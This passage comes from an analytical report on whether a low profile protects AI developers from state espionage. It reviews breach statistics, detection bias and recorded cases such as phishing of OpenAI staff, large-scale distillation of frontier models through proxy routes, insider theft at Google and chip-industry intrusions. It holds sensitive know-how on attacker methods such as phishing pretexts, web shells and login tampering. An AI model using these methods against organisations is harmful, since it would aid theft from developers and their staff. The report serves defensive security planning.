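The contrast in the right-hand column seems to separate the effect of visibility from that of size. By these estimates, being publicly traded raises an institution's odds of a hack as much as about 10,600 extra employees would. Growing from 40 to 400 staff would raise a developer's odds by only about 8%. If being listed were a good measure of visibility, a small developer with a famous founder would get little protection from being small, and a large but little-known one might be fairly safe.

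Neither number fully supports that conclusion. In the model, 100 extra employees have the same proportional effect on a firm of ten people as on a firm of 10,000. The average institution in the sample has about seven employees, and 90% have 13 or fewer, so a few very large employers probably strongly influence the estimate. Kamiya and colleagues, who measured size by assets on a logarithmic scale, found a substantial effect. The 2.12% figure is therefore a poor guide to the difference between a developer with 40 staff and one with 400.

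Much of the 9.32 figure probably reflects the number of places hackers could attack, which has more to do with a company's size than its visibility. A listed company may have hundreds of branches, and a hack at any of them counts as a hack of the institution. When Chang and colleagues compared individual sites, the effect of listing fell to 2.68. This smaller figure is more useful for this question, and it stayed between about 2.6 and 3.4 when they changed how they matched names and handled missing data.

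Even the smaller figure only roughly indicates the effect of visibility. Listed companies publish accounts and attract press coverage, but they also tend to have more money and more customer records to steal. Unlisted companies can also be well known, as the press coverage of Safe Superintelligence shows.

Most of the hacked sites in Chang and colleagues' study belonged to private companies or government, and many had fewer than 20 employees. The comparison group shows that small sites were common among the victims because most workplaces are small, so the victim counts alone are not evidence that hackers prefer small targets.

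### Firms that say they have secrets

*Trade secrets and cyber security breaches* (Ettredge, Guo and Li, 2018) came closer than either of the larger studies to testing whether firms attract attacks by revealing that they have something worth stealing. The researchers searched the annual reports of listed US companies for mentions of trade secrets and checked whether a breach followed within the next year. Companies rarely describe their secrets in these reports, so an attacker learns little more than that the secrets exist.

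*Firms that refer in annual reports to their trade secrets* (American Accounting Association, 2018), a press summary, describes a study of 591 breaches and 39,992 annual reports from 2006 to 2014, 12,542 of which mentioned trade secrets. Companies that mentioned trade secrets were about 30% more likely to have a breach, an increase from roughly 1.4% to 1.8% a year.

The association was stronger for young firms and those with fewer employees. Ettredge and colleagues suggest that these firms' secrets may be more valuable, or that attackers may have fewer other ways to get them, such as hiring away staff. Another possible explanation is that disclosure raises n more for a little-known firm, because attackers already assume that a famous one has secrets. If so, a small AI developer would have more to lose than a large one from announcing a breakthrough.

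The result also held in comparisons of each firm with itself over time, which remove lasting differences between firms, such as industry. But a company may start mentioning trade secrets because it has just developed some valuable ones. Its visibility and its value to a thief would then rise together, and the comparison couldn't separate their effects. Some of the "secrets" were customer data, and about a third of the breaches were in finance, insurance and real estate, which suggests many of the attackers were ordinary criminals looking for money.

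### Criminals and spies choose different victims

Most of the attacks that Kamiya et al. and Chang et al. counted were probably criminal too. In Kamiya et al.'s sample, 74% of attacks involved financial information such as bank and card details. Criminals can sell card numbers from almost any retailer, so it makes sense for them to attack firms with many customers. A frontier developer with few or no customers could still interest a state attacker.

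Spies and criminals also tend to target different industries. Verizon's *2020–2021 Cyber-Espionage Report* (2020) classed about 10% of the breaches it studied from 2014 to 2020 as espionage. The Record's *Cyber-Espionage Attacks Disproportionately Target These Industries* reported that about 31% of the espionage incidents hit the public sector, and that manufacturers, professional services firms and information companies were also frequent victims. Banks and healthcare organisations, which criminals often attack, were a lower priority for spies. Given these differences, there is little reason to expect a factor such as 2.68 to apply to both kinds of attacker.

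Data on espionage victims would be more relevant, but little of it records how large or prominent they were. *Surprisingly Small* (Searle and Vivian, 2021) uses data on listed firms named as victims in US criminal cases over trade secrets. The data can't show whether obscurity helps because it includes no unlisted firms. *Cybersecurity threats in FinTech*, a 2023 literature review, mentions a study by Härting and colleagues in which exposure to industrial espionage depended on a firm's technological and innovative capacity and not on size alone. That fits the counterclaim, but the review gives no figures.

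*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) has the best available dataset. It covers 164 publicly known attempts at economic espionage against US firms, compiled from court filings, government announcements, news articles and security companies' reports. Of these attempts, 126 succeeded. The paper attributes 79% of the attempts to China. Semiconductors were the most frequent target, and 88% of the targeted industries made products with both civilian and military uses, compared with 47% of industries overall.

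Kao and Tadepalli ranked the listed victims by revenue within their industries. In more than half of the cases, the victim was one of the three largest listed firms in its industry under a narrow official classification. The victims' ranks were much more evenly distributed when they used broader industry groups.

This is some evidence that spies look for the leader in a particular technology and care less about prominence in the wider economy. A company can dominate a specialised market and be little known outside it, and an AI developer with the best model for one important purpose might be in that position. But revenue is a poor measure of technical leadership in AI, since a developer can have a frontier model before it has sold anything.

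The ranking also leaves out unlisted firms. Of the 142 victims that Kao and Tadepalli could identify, 34 had never been listed or owned by a listed company. Private companies therefore do suffer theft, but we can't tell whether they were safer than listed ones without knowing how many private companies had comparable secrets.

Many of these cases didn't involve hackers. Orbit Irrigation, an American maker of sprinklers, lost pricing information to a Chinese competitor through the operations manager of its plant in China. At the paint company Valspar, a technical director downloaded trade secrets to take to a new job at a competitor's Shanghai office, but police arrested him before he could hand them over. An insider knows what the company has, whatever its public profile, so n is 1 from the start. In many other cases the thief planned to found a start-up or supply a small business, so the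 dataset covers economic espionage in general, and only part of it concerns state attackers.

Chang and colleagues compared organisations that suffered breaches of personal data with a large sample that did not. No public dataset appears to allow the same comparison for state hacking. Without it, a list of prominent victims can't show how much their prominence contributed to their being hacked.

### How detection bias distorts the record

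All these studies count attacks that somebody noticed and made public. In terms of the earlier formula, they measure

recorded rate = n × c × s × r

where r is the chance that a successful attack gets into the record. Suppose a famous firm and an obscure one each have a 10% yearly risk of a successful attack. If the famous firm detects and reports 80% of them and the obscure firm 20%, the record will show rates of 8% and 2%. The famous firm will look four times as likely to be a victim although the risks are equal.

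Chang and colleagues' results are more vulnerable to this problem than Kamiya and colleagues', because most of the organisations in their sample are tiny. If a hack at a listed company's site were 2.68 times as likely to be recorded as a hack at another organisation's site, that alone would account for the whole establishment-level effect. The gap in detection should be smaller among listed firms, so it is less likely to explain the Fortune 500 result.

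The bias could also go the other way. Chang and colleagues point out that large companies may have both reasons and resources to hide attacks, and they don't guess which effect is stronger. Kamiya and colleagues rely on state laws that require firms to notify people whose personal data they have lost. As a check, they searched news reports for 2012 and found 18 attacks, 17 of which were already in the database. This suggests that the database includes most attacks that journalists heard of, but the check can't reveal attacks that nobody noticed. The notification laws cover personal data, so they would not require a developer to announce the theft of its weights or training methods.

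Counting only successful attacks may also hide part of the effect of obscurity. If a famous firm stops a larger share of attacks than an obscure one, the gap in attempted attacks is larger than the gap in successful ones. For example, if attempts succeed half as often at the famous firm, and the same share of successful attacks is recorded at both, then 2.5 times as many recorded attacks would mean that the famous firm faced about five times as many attempts. Kamiya and colleagues had no data on failed attacks, so they couldn't check for this distortion.

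Detection bias is probably worse for espionage than for crime. In the 40 attacks for which Kamiya and colleagues could find how long the victim took to discover the breach, the median was about two weeks. In Verizon's espionage cases, discovery usually took months or years. In Kao and Tadepalli's data, the median time from the start of an espionage case to its public announcement was 2.2 years, and they describe the cases they found as the tip of the iceberg.

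The public record also depends on who investigates, since much of what the public knows about state hacking comes from security companies. Lennart Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zurich who built a dataset from these companies' reports, notes that advanced attackers routinely target civil society groups as well as states and large organisations, but that the civil society groups rarely get the same attention. A small AI developer that couldn't pay for an investigation might be missing from the record for similar reasons.

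## Recorded state campaigns against AI developers

Public cases of a state targeting an AI developer are rare, and the evidence of state involvement is often weak. The known victims include OpenAI and a British company that US prosecutors did not name.

### Campaigns against the prominent labs

In May 2024, someone posing as a ChatGPT user with a problem sent emails to a few OpenAI employees. The emails carried an archive called "some problems.zip". Opening the file inside would have displayed a document listing supposed ChatGPT error messages while installing SugarGh0st, a program that lets an intruder control a computer, record keystrokes and copy data.

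*Security Brief*, from the email security company Proofpoint, described the campaign and attributed it to a group Proofpoint calls SweetSpecter. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten intended victims, all of whom seemed to be directly connected to one leading US AI organisation, which it did not name. In October, OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) confirmed that the group had targeted its staff.

OpenAI's security team contacted the employees and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their work accounts. The group had also emailed their personal addresses, which an employer's filters don't normally cover, and OpenAI's account is less clear about what happened to those messages.

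The link to a state is plausible but unproven. Researchers at Cisco Talos, another security group, had concluded from traces of language in earlier attacks that the operators spoke Chinese. Proofpoint found the same traces but had no other intelligence about the operators' identity, and it could not tie the campaign to a particular state objective with high confidence. OpenAI wrote of a "suspected China-based adversary", relying on a source it did not name. The group's other targets, including a South Asian government organisation and an international media organisation, suggest espionage more than theft. Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, notes that China's government has repeatedly denied US allegations of hacking.

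SweetSpecter's method depended on the target being visible. Almost all the addresses in the group's known campaigns appeared to be public. The emails described a problem with ChatGPT, which made sense only because OpenAI has a product with many users, and asked for a connection to "technical personnel". A lab with no customers and no public staff list would have been harder to approach in this way, so this case is the best support in the record for the claim that obscurity reduces spear phishing.

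The case fits less well with the argument that state attackers must ration scarce tools. SugarGh0st is a variant of an old and widely available program, and Proofpoint considered neither the malware nor the method sophisticated. Sending ten more emails to a second lab would have taken the group very little effort. Perhaps it knew of no other lab worth targeting, or wanted something only OpenAI had. It may also have emailed other labs without anyone noticing.

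The distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok was a much larger campaign and, according to the US government, it succeeded. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024.

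Some requests went directly to the AI developers' own services, and others went through cloud providers or resellers that hide who the customer is. The companies also used a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. They spread requests over several routes so that no single provider would see the whole pattern, and switched routes automatically when an AI developer blocked one.

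According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, this shortened the companies' development times and cut their training costs. They say, for example, that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Some details look careless. The agencies say DeepSeek's distillation took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, among the models it distilled.

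The agencies' only claim about the state's role is that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". That does not mean the government ordered the activity, and all six accused companies build and sell their own models. This evidence suggests that they are commercial competitors whose behaviour Beijing probably tolerates.

Every model the agencies name belongs to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Elon Musk's AI business. These developers are well known, but their models were also among the most capable available, and anyone could pay to use them. It is therefore unclear from this campaign whether fame, capability or public access attracted the attackers. Isolating the effect of fame would require a comparison with a little-known developer that sold an equally capable model to the public, and the agencies name no such company.

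There are small hints that capability mattered more than fame. The agencies say that the Chinese companies tried to distil the best capabilities of each US frontier model. Their lists for DeepSeek and Moonshot AI contain 12 entries for OpenAI's models, ten for Anthropic's, six for Google's and only two for Grok, although Musk's company gets plenty of publicity. But these are counts of model versions, and a single version could account for most of the data.

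### A British AI firm among hundreds of victims

The best-documented attack on a less prominent AI company appears in the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of two Chinese hackers, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi. The last of the 25 numbered victims it lists is a "U.K. artificial intelligence and cancer research firm", whose network prosecutors say the pair compromised in April 2020.

Around 1 April, Li used a web shell on the firm's network. A web shell is a small program that an intruder leaves on a server to run commands remotely. The address of this one suggests that it was inside Confluence, a common program for sharing internal documents, where a research company might keep its plans and methods.

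It is unclear whether the hackers took anything from the British firm. Prosecutors allege only that the pair compromised its network. They estimate how much data the pair stole from 21 of the 25 victims, with amounts of up to 1.2 terabytes.

The hackers' connection to China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service, is much more specific than anything known about SweetSpecter. When Li had trouble breaking into the mail server of a Burmese human rights group, a ministry officer allegedly gave him malware that exploited an unknown flaw in a popular browser. But the two men also stole for their own profit, and Li once demanded $15,000 from a software company by threatening to publish its source code. The indictment doesn't specify whether they targeted the British firm for the ministry or for themselves. The US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers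 Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* also notes that the charges are allegations.

Most hacking cases don't reveal how the victims were chosen, but prosecutors describe it here. The pair researched companies on business news sites, consulting firms' websites and search engines, then typically stole whatever each victim was best known for. They usually broke in through publicly known flaws in common software, some announced so recently that many users had not yet installed the fix.

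A company that never appeared in the business press would have been harder to find by this method. But it took little to attract the pair's interest. Their victims included a Lithuanian gaming company and a German maker of construction software, and prosecutors say the 25 are a small percentage of the hundreds they compromised. Exploiting known flaws takes few resources, so hackers who rely on them can attack companies that few people have heard of.

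The pair also broke into some companies to steal information from others. They hacked a scientific research and testing company and took information belonging to a range of its clients, including two pharmaceutical companies. A low profile gives a company little protection against attacks on its suppliers.

The British case is a limited test of whether obscurity protects a developer. BreakingNews.ie (2020) also reported it without naming the company, so outsiders can't check how large or well known the firm was. Nothing suggests it was a frontier developer. The hackers may also have cared more about medicine than AI, since Li later scouted the network of a Massachusetts biotech firm working on cancer treatment, and the pair spent part of that year probing companies with COVID-19 projects.

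Investigators first discovered the pair's hacking on computers at the Hanford Site, a US Department of Energy facility in Washington state, according to William Hyslop, the US attorney whose office brought the charges. If the pair had not hacked Hanford, the public might never have heard about the British firm.

### An insider at Google and job applicants from North Korea

The most prominent prosecution over stolen AI secrets concerned an insider, and the claim that he was linked to the Chinese state failed in court. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account.

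Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) describes material on Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Prosecutors eventually alleged that Ding, the engineer, took more than 1,000 files. The files concerned the hardware and software used to train large models, not model weights, so the closest category is algorithmic secrets.

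In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit China's government. The theft convictions stood, and in September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison.

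Most of the evidence of a state connection came from Ding's own efforts to raise money and win support. He had founded a start-up in China, Zhisuan, and in late 2023 he applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's municipal government. Chhabria wrote in the order that the evidence merely suggested Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the Chinese government.

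In October 2026, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities over the theft of Google trade secrets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) identifies them as Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected with MiraclePlus. The sanctions law covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of US trade secrets, with or without a link to a foreign government. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

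A low profile might make a lab's secrets harder to sell, though it can't hide them from the lab's own engineers. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Investors could see why that might be valuable without understanding the files. An engineer who left an unknown lab with equally good methods would have to prove that they worked. But an intelligence service with its own AI specialists could test the methods itself, so a low profile would deter entrepreneurs more than spies.

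Even Google's security team was slow to stop the theft. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, Google detected and reported the copying, but Ding had been uploading files for about a year. In December 2023, shortly before he resigned, he was still able to download them to his own computer.

North Korea's infiltration of technology companies is far more firmly linked to a state, though its main purpose is to earn money. North Korean workers apply for remote jobs under borrowed or false identities, and their wages help the government offset the effects of sanctions. *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (2025), from the login software company Okta, concludes that the scheme threatens nearly every industry that hires remotely.

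Anvilogic, a security company, quotes Okta's finding that these workers had over 6,500 initial job interviews at more than 5,000 companies up to mid-2025. That is about 1.3 interviews per company, so the applicants were not concentrating on a few famous employers. Okta says they choose targets opportunistically, depending on which companies offer remote technical jobs. The Record reports that Okta also saw a "marked" increase in attempts to get jobs at AI companies or in AI roles elsewhere.

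The US Department of Justice says that workers in the scheme gained access to source code and sensitive data at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Some of the data fell under US export controls on military technology. The workers had access from about 19 January to 2 April 2024. Prosecutors did not name the company. Because it makes equipment for the military, its data may have been sensitive for reasons that have little to do with AI.

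Low visibility does little to protect a small frontier developer from the North Korean scheme. An applicant needs to know only that a company is hiring, and can learn what it has after starting work. Most applicants want a salary, but Okta mentions a few cases in which workers used their access for espionage or extortion. A lab that meets every candidate in person is in much less danger than one that hurriedly hires remote contractors, however well known either lab is.

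### Two intrusions with no known state role

People often mention two other incidents in discussions of state espionage, although no public evidence connects either of them to a government.

The New York Times reported, based on anonymous sources, that in early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. According to the summary of that report in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology but did not reach the systems where the company builds and houses its models.

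OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the breach in April 2023 but did not announce it publicly, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. FOX Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* reports that they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not inform federal law enforcement. They may well have been right, but the decision gave the FBI no chance to check. The theft stayed out of the news for more than a year, even though OpenAI was by then one of the most closely watched companies in the world.

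The other incident involved Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected companies. A small group of outsiders got access to it in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web reports that they belonged to a private Discord group that gathers information about unreleased AI models. They appear to have guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named others.

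Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for a contractor of Anthropic's. The group also used information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies with training. Its members kept using the model, but reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

The developer's fame probably contributed to this incident. Hobbyists are unlikely to set up a chat group to look for the unreleased models of a lab they have never heard of, so an obscure developer should face less risk from them. But a state attacker could have used the same contractor and leaked information, and would have had no reason to show the results to a journalist.

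### Why small labs are missing from the record

None of the known victims is a small frontier developer. Comparing how each state-linked case became known helps in judging what that absence means.

| Case | Target | Link to a state | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| SweetSpecter, 2024 | OpenAI | Suspected Chinese group; no proof of government direction | A security company noticed the emails, and OpenAI later published its own account |
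| Distillation, since at least late 2024 | Developers of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | Chinese government "likely" aware | Three US agencies issued a public warning |
| Li and Dong, 2020 | Unnamed British AI and cancer research firm | Hackers sometimes worked for Chinese intelligence; unclear in this instance | An investigation into intrusions at a US government site |
| Linwei Ding, 2022–2023 | Google | Judge found the evidence insufficient | Google detected the theft and reported it |
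| North Korean IT workers, 2024 | Unnamed Californian defence contractor | State scheme, mainly to raise money | US prosecution of people who helped the workers |

The cases at OpenAI and Google became public partly because both companies had people who could investigate and report what they found. In the SweetSpecter case, a security company was already following the group and recognised its tools. The two unnamed companies are known only because American investigators were pursuing much larger schemes. A small lab that received a similar email might delete it, or never learn that an employee had opened it.

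SweetSpecter targeted a few people at a prominent lab, whereas Li and Dong and the North Korean applicants worked through hundreds or thousands of organisations and reached some that were much less prominent. This is consistent with obscurity reducing personal approaches but doing little against broad campaigns. However, the evidence on personal approaches comes from a single campaign, which failed.

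The lack of public cases at small labs is weak evidence that state groups target them less, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that suspected state groups target the staff of small labs, taken together, as often as the staff of prominent labs, but that a campaign against a small lab is only a tenth as likely to become public. The cases here include one such campaign against a prominent lab, SweetSpecter, so the expected number of public cases at small labs would be about 0.1. If campaigns happen independently of one another, the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.1), or about 90%, compared with 100% if state groups never targeted small labs at all.

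An empty record is therefore almost as likely if states regularly attack small labs as if they never do. Even if campaigns against both kinds of lab were equally likely to become public, the expected number of public campaigns against small labs would be one, and the chance of seeing none would still be e^(−1), or about 37%.

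## Recorded hacking and recruitment in the chip industry

The chip industry has a much fuller public record of espionage than AI does, and the victims include firms that few people outside the industry could name. Like AI, the industry has a few famous companies and many lesser-known ones. The famous ones include TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The lesser-known ones are specialists that supply chemicals, parts, testing and packaging.

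China's government has openly set out to catch up in chipmaking. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes self-sufficiency in chips as one of President Xi Jinping's highest priorities. Chinese intelligence is almost certainly interested in the industry, so recorded cases of hacking and recruitment can show how far that interest extends beyond the famous companies.

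### The 2025 phishing campaigns in Taiwan

Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* describes three groups that sent phishing emails between March and June 2025 to Taiwan's chip industry and to people who study it. Proofpoint considers all three Chinese state-sponsored and thinks their motive was most likely espionage. All three have "UNK" in their names, a label Proofpoint uses for groups it has not followed for long.

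| Group | When | Who received the emails | Pretext |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNK_SparkyCarp | March | A Taiwanese chip company that the group had also targeted in November 2024 | A warning about the security of the recipient's account |
| UNK_DropPitch | April and May | Investment analysts who cover Taiwanese chip and technology companies | An invented investment firm offering to collaborate |
| UNK_FistBump | May and June | Recruitment staff at chip design, manufacturing, packaging, testing and supply firms | A graduate student looking for a job |

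UNK_FistBump sent its job applications from Taiwanese university email accounts that it had probably hijacked. The subject lines named engineering posts and National Taiwan University. Each email carried either a password-protected archive or a PDF with a link to one. Opening the file inside displayed a harmless document, such as a CV, and installed software that gave the group control of the computer. The group first used Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that hackers often misuse, then switched in late May to Voldemort, a custom program that received its instructions through Google Sheets.

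A fake job application requires much less knowledge of the target than SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI, which made sense only because ChatGPT had users. An attacker can send one to any company that is hiring, and recruiters have to open documents from strangers. An AI lab with no product would be just as exposed to this method if it advertised its vacancies.

UNK_DropPitch's operators made typing errors in their commands, which suggests they entered them by hand. They first looked around inside a victim's computer, then installed a more permanent remote-control tool only if the target seemed interesting. As in the SolarWinds case, they chose which victims to focus on only after breaking in, so looking uninteresting from outside would not protect a lab with valuable weights.

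Reuters' *China-linked hackers target Taiwan's chip industry with increasing attacks, researchers say* reports that the hackers targeted about 15 to 20 organisations, ranging from small businesses to large global enterprises, which the researchers would not name. Mark Kelly, a Proofpoint researcher, said Proofpoint had never before seen anyone target some of them. The narrowest campaigns consisted of one or two emails to particular people, while broader attempts on a company involved up to 80.

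TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, told Reuters that these groups often target "peripheral suppliers or related industries". For example, it said that in June a China-linked group it calls Amoeba sent phishing emails to an unnamed chemical company that played a critical role in the chip supply chain.

These reports show that suspected state groups target small and peripheral firms in an industry that matters to their government, but not that a small firm runs the same risk as a large one. Suppose that the emails went to all ten large companies in the industry and to ten of its 500 small firms. Half the targets would be small firms, but only 2% of small firms would have been targeted. TeamT5 had also seen more phishing aimed at the industry, though it had not seen "a wide or general phenomenon".

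Kelly's remark may reflect a wider search by the groups, or Proofpoint may have started to see more of their activity. Before March 2025, Proofpoint had directly observed only sporadic targeting of chip firms, although others had published reports of it. Proofpoint also says that many established Chinese groups have moved from phishing to other methods, such as breaking into devices at the edge of a company's network. Its email data may therefore miss some of the most capable attackers. Reuters could not determine whether any of the 2025 attempts succeeded.

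### Break-ins at leading chip firms

Some intrusions at leading chip companies have been long and successful. The *Chimera APT Threat Report*, by the security company CyCraft, covers attacks in 2018 and 2019 on chip companies at the Hsinchu science park, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry. CyCraft attributed the attacks to one group, which it named Chimera and suspected of operating from China. The names of the stolen files suggested that they included chip documents, software development kits and source code.

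CyCraft describes two victims in detail, each a global leader in its market segment. Company A was already paying CyCraft to monitor its systems, and CyCraft found malicious activity there spanning two days in December 2019. Company B noticed something suspicious while upgrading its network, and investigators found that the hackers had been inside its network from October 2018 to November 2019.

At both companies, the hackers altered the login software in a central server's memory so that it accepted a master password of their own. Employees could still log in as usual, which made the change hard to notice.

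The group's targets went beyond one or two big names. CyCraft counted more than seven chip companies among the victims and found that the hackers had also targeted subsidiaries and competitors. In its presentation, CyCraft called the campaign "an attack on the entire industry surface". The earlier campaign against US drone companies was similarly broad.

Chimera was also inside the network of NXP, a large Dutch chipmaker, from late 2017 to early 2020. Investigators discovered the breach while working on a similar attack on the airline Transavia, when they noticed connections from NXP's internet addresses (van Gerven, *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years*, citing the Dutch newspaper NRC). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) lists China as the suspected sponsor and reports that the hackers monitored employees' communications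 and stole chip designs.

The NXP case shows that large, well-known companies don't always catch intruders quickly. The obvious difference between companies A and B was that A paid someone to watch its network, which a lab with 40 employees could also do.

Leaked passwords seem to have helped Chimera break into chip companies. IO+'s *Chinese cyber espionage exposes years-long grip on Dutch chip giant*, a summary of NRC's investigation, says the hackers used account details from earlier breaches at services such as LinkedIn or Facebook. CyCraft believed the intruders at company A had found a working password in a separate leak. Such leaks also affect employees of obscure companies.

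The evidence about who attacked ASML is much weaker. ASML (2015) announced that hackers had got into a limited part of its systems and that its staff had discovered them quickly. It had found no sign that they reached valuable files, but could not be certain who they were. Anonymous sources quoted by a Dutch technology website blamed China's government, according to *ASML says computer systems briefly compromised, no key data accessed*.

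ASML also suffered an insider theft in 2015, when employees of its software subsidiary in Silicon Valley copied large files onto USB sticks. Tom's Hardware's *ASML Defends Chinese Government Following Espionage Accusations* reports that the company denied any link between that theft and the Chinese government.

### How an intelligence service recruits an engineer

An unusually detailed account of recruitment comes from aerospace, another industry in which China wants to catch up. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Xu* (2024) is an appeals court ruling on Xu Yanjun, an officer in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security. Between 2013 and 2018 he tried to obtain trade secrets from several aviation companies. His approach to David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation, followed these steps:

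1. Xu worked with experts from state-owned aviation companies or a university in Nanjing. They discussed the desired technology with him before a foreign engineer's visit, met the engineer and later assessed what they had learned and whether to ask for more.
2. He looked for suitable people, generally ones with connections to China. Zheng specialised in GE's composite fan blades.
3. In March 2017 a man who claimed to run the university's international office contacted Zheng through LinkedIn. He invited Zheng to give a talk and suggested composite materials in aircraft engines as the subject.
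4. Zheng travelled to Nanjing that May, met Xu under a false name and received $3,500 for the talk and his travel. Xu invited him to come back.
5. In early 2018 Xu asked for technical specifications, then for a list of the files on Zheng's work computer. Finally, he asked Zheng to bring the computer to a meeting in Europe.

The FBI interviewed Zheng in November 2017 and was directing his side of the conversation by the fifth step. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, when he was carrying $7,000 in envelopes and blank memory cards. A US court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

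Zheng had told his hosts at the start that he could not share GE's proprietary information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation. Before the trip, he downloaded five restricted training documents to his own computer. An employer that relies on staff to report such invitations could easily miss one.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, Xu gave an agent in Chicago the names of at least nine people in the United States, and the agent obtained background reports on them. Xu's colleagues also hacked or copied visitors' computers in their hotel rooms while other officers took the visitors to dinner.

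The department says that Xu targeted companies recognised as leaders in aviation. Besides GE employees, he pursued engineers and managers at Boeing, Honeywell, the French engine maker Safran and the less widely known Stork Fokker. This is evidence that reputation attracts recruiters, but the reputation that mattered was probably technical, because Xu was working with aviation experts who could tell which companies were ahead. A lab that AI specialists admired might likewise attract recruiters without being famous.

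Recruitment is also slow and labor-intensive. Thirteen months passed between the LinkedIn message and the planned meeting in Belgium, and the operation involved travel, payments, false identities and several officers. An intelligence service can't do this for every engineer in an industry, so the recruitment operation supports the case for obscurity more strongly than the phishing campaigns do.

#### Job adverts and front companies

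Recruiters can save effort by getting their targets to come to them. In June 2026 the security services of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about Chinese military intelligence. Their statement, quoted in Bloomberg's *US and ‘Five Eyes’ allies warn of LinkedIn China spying threat* (2026), describes officers posing as employees of consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms and advertising jobs for foreign policy and defence analysts. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* mentions thousands of adverts and front companies outside China.

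The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from New Zealand's intelligence service (NZSIS) lists security clearance holders, military personnel and people with sensitive government information as particularly at risk. Its warning also covers anyone with "privileged information", which could include an AI researcher, but it is better evidence of how the recruiters work than of whether they are approaching AI labs.

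A recruiter could discover a previously unknown lab by posting a false advert for a machine learning job. Applicants normally describe their current work, so a single CV or interview might reveal what the lab was training. In the earlier formula, n could rise to 1 without any search for the lab. Keeping staff off professional networks makes it harder for a recruiter to contact them first, but it doesn't stop them from answering adverts.

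### Taiwan's poaching cases

Chinese chip companies also hide their identity when recruiting staff. In March 2025 Taiwan's investigation bureau sent 180 people to search 34 premises and interview 90 people in connection with 11 companies. The bureau had investigated more than 100 cases since setting up a task force on poaching in 2020, according to Blanchard (2025), *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*.

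One of the 11 was SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. The bureau said SMIC had set up a subsidiary near Hsinchu that posed as a Samoan company to try to hire engineers. Other companies pretended to be Taiwanese, sent headhunters to work with local employment agencies or ran unregistered offices. heise online's *Taiwan* gives the example of Shenzhen Torey Microelectronics, which allegedly opened two offices under false names. Its managers reportedly passed research results to the parent company in China on a regular basis.

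Investigators carried out a similar operation a year later, searching 49 locations, questioning 90 people and investigating 11 Chinese firms (Lee, Reuters, March 2026). The bureau still gave its total as "more than 100", so the published figures don't show whether poaching is increasing.

They are also not counts of espionage cases. Taiwanese law bars Chinese investment in parts of the industry, including chip design, so a Chinese company may hide its ownership just to open an office and hire people. Some of these companies may have wanted only skilled staff. An AI lab could lose its algorithmic secrets the same way if a competitor hired its researchers and encouraged them to use what they knew.

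#### Whether the engineers came from famous employers

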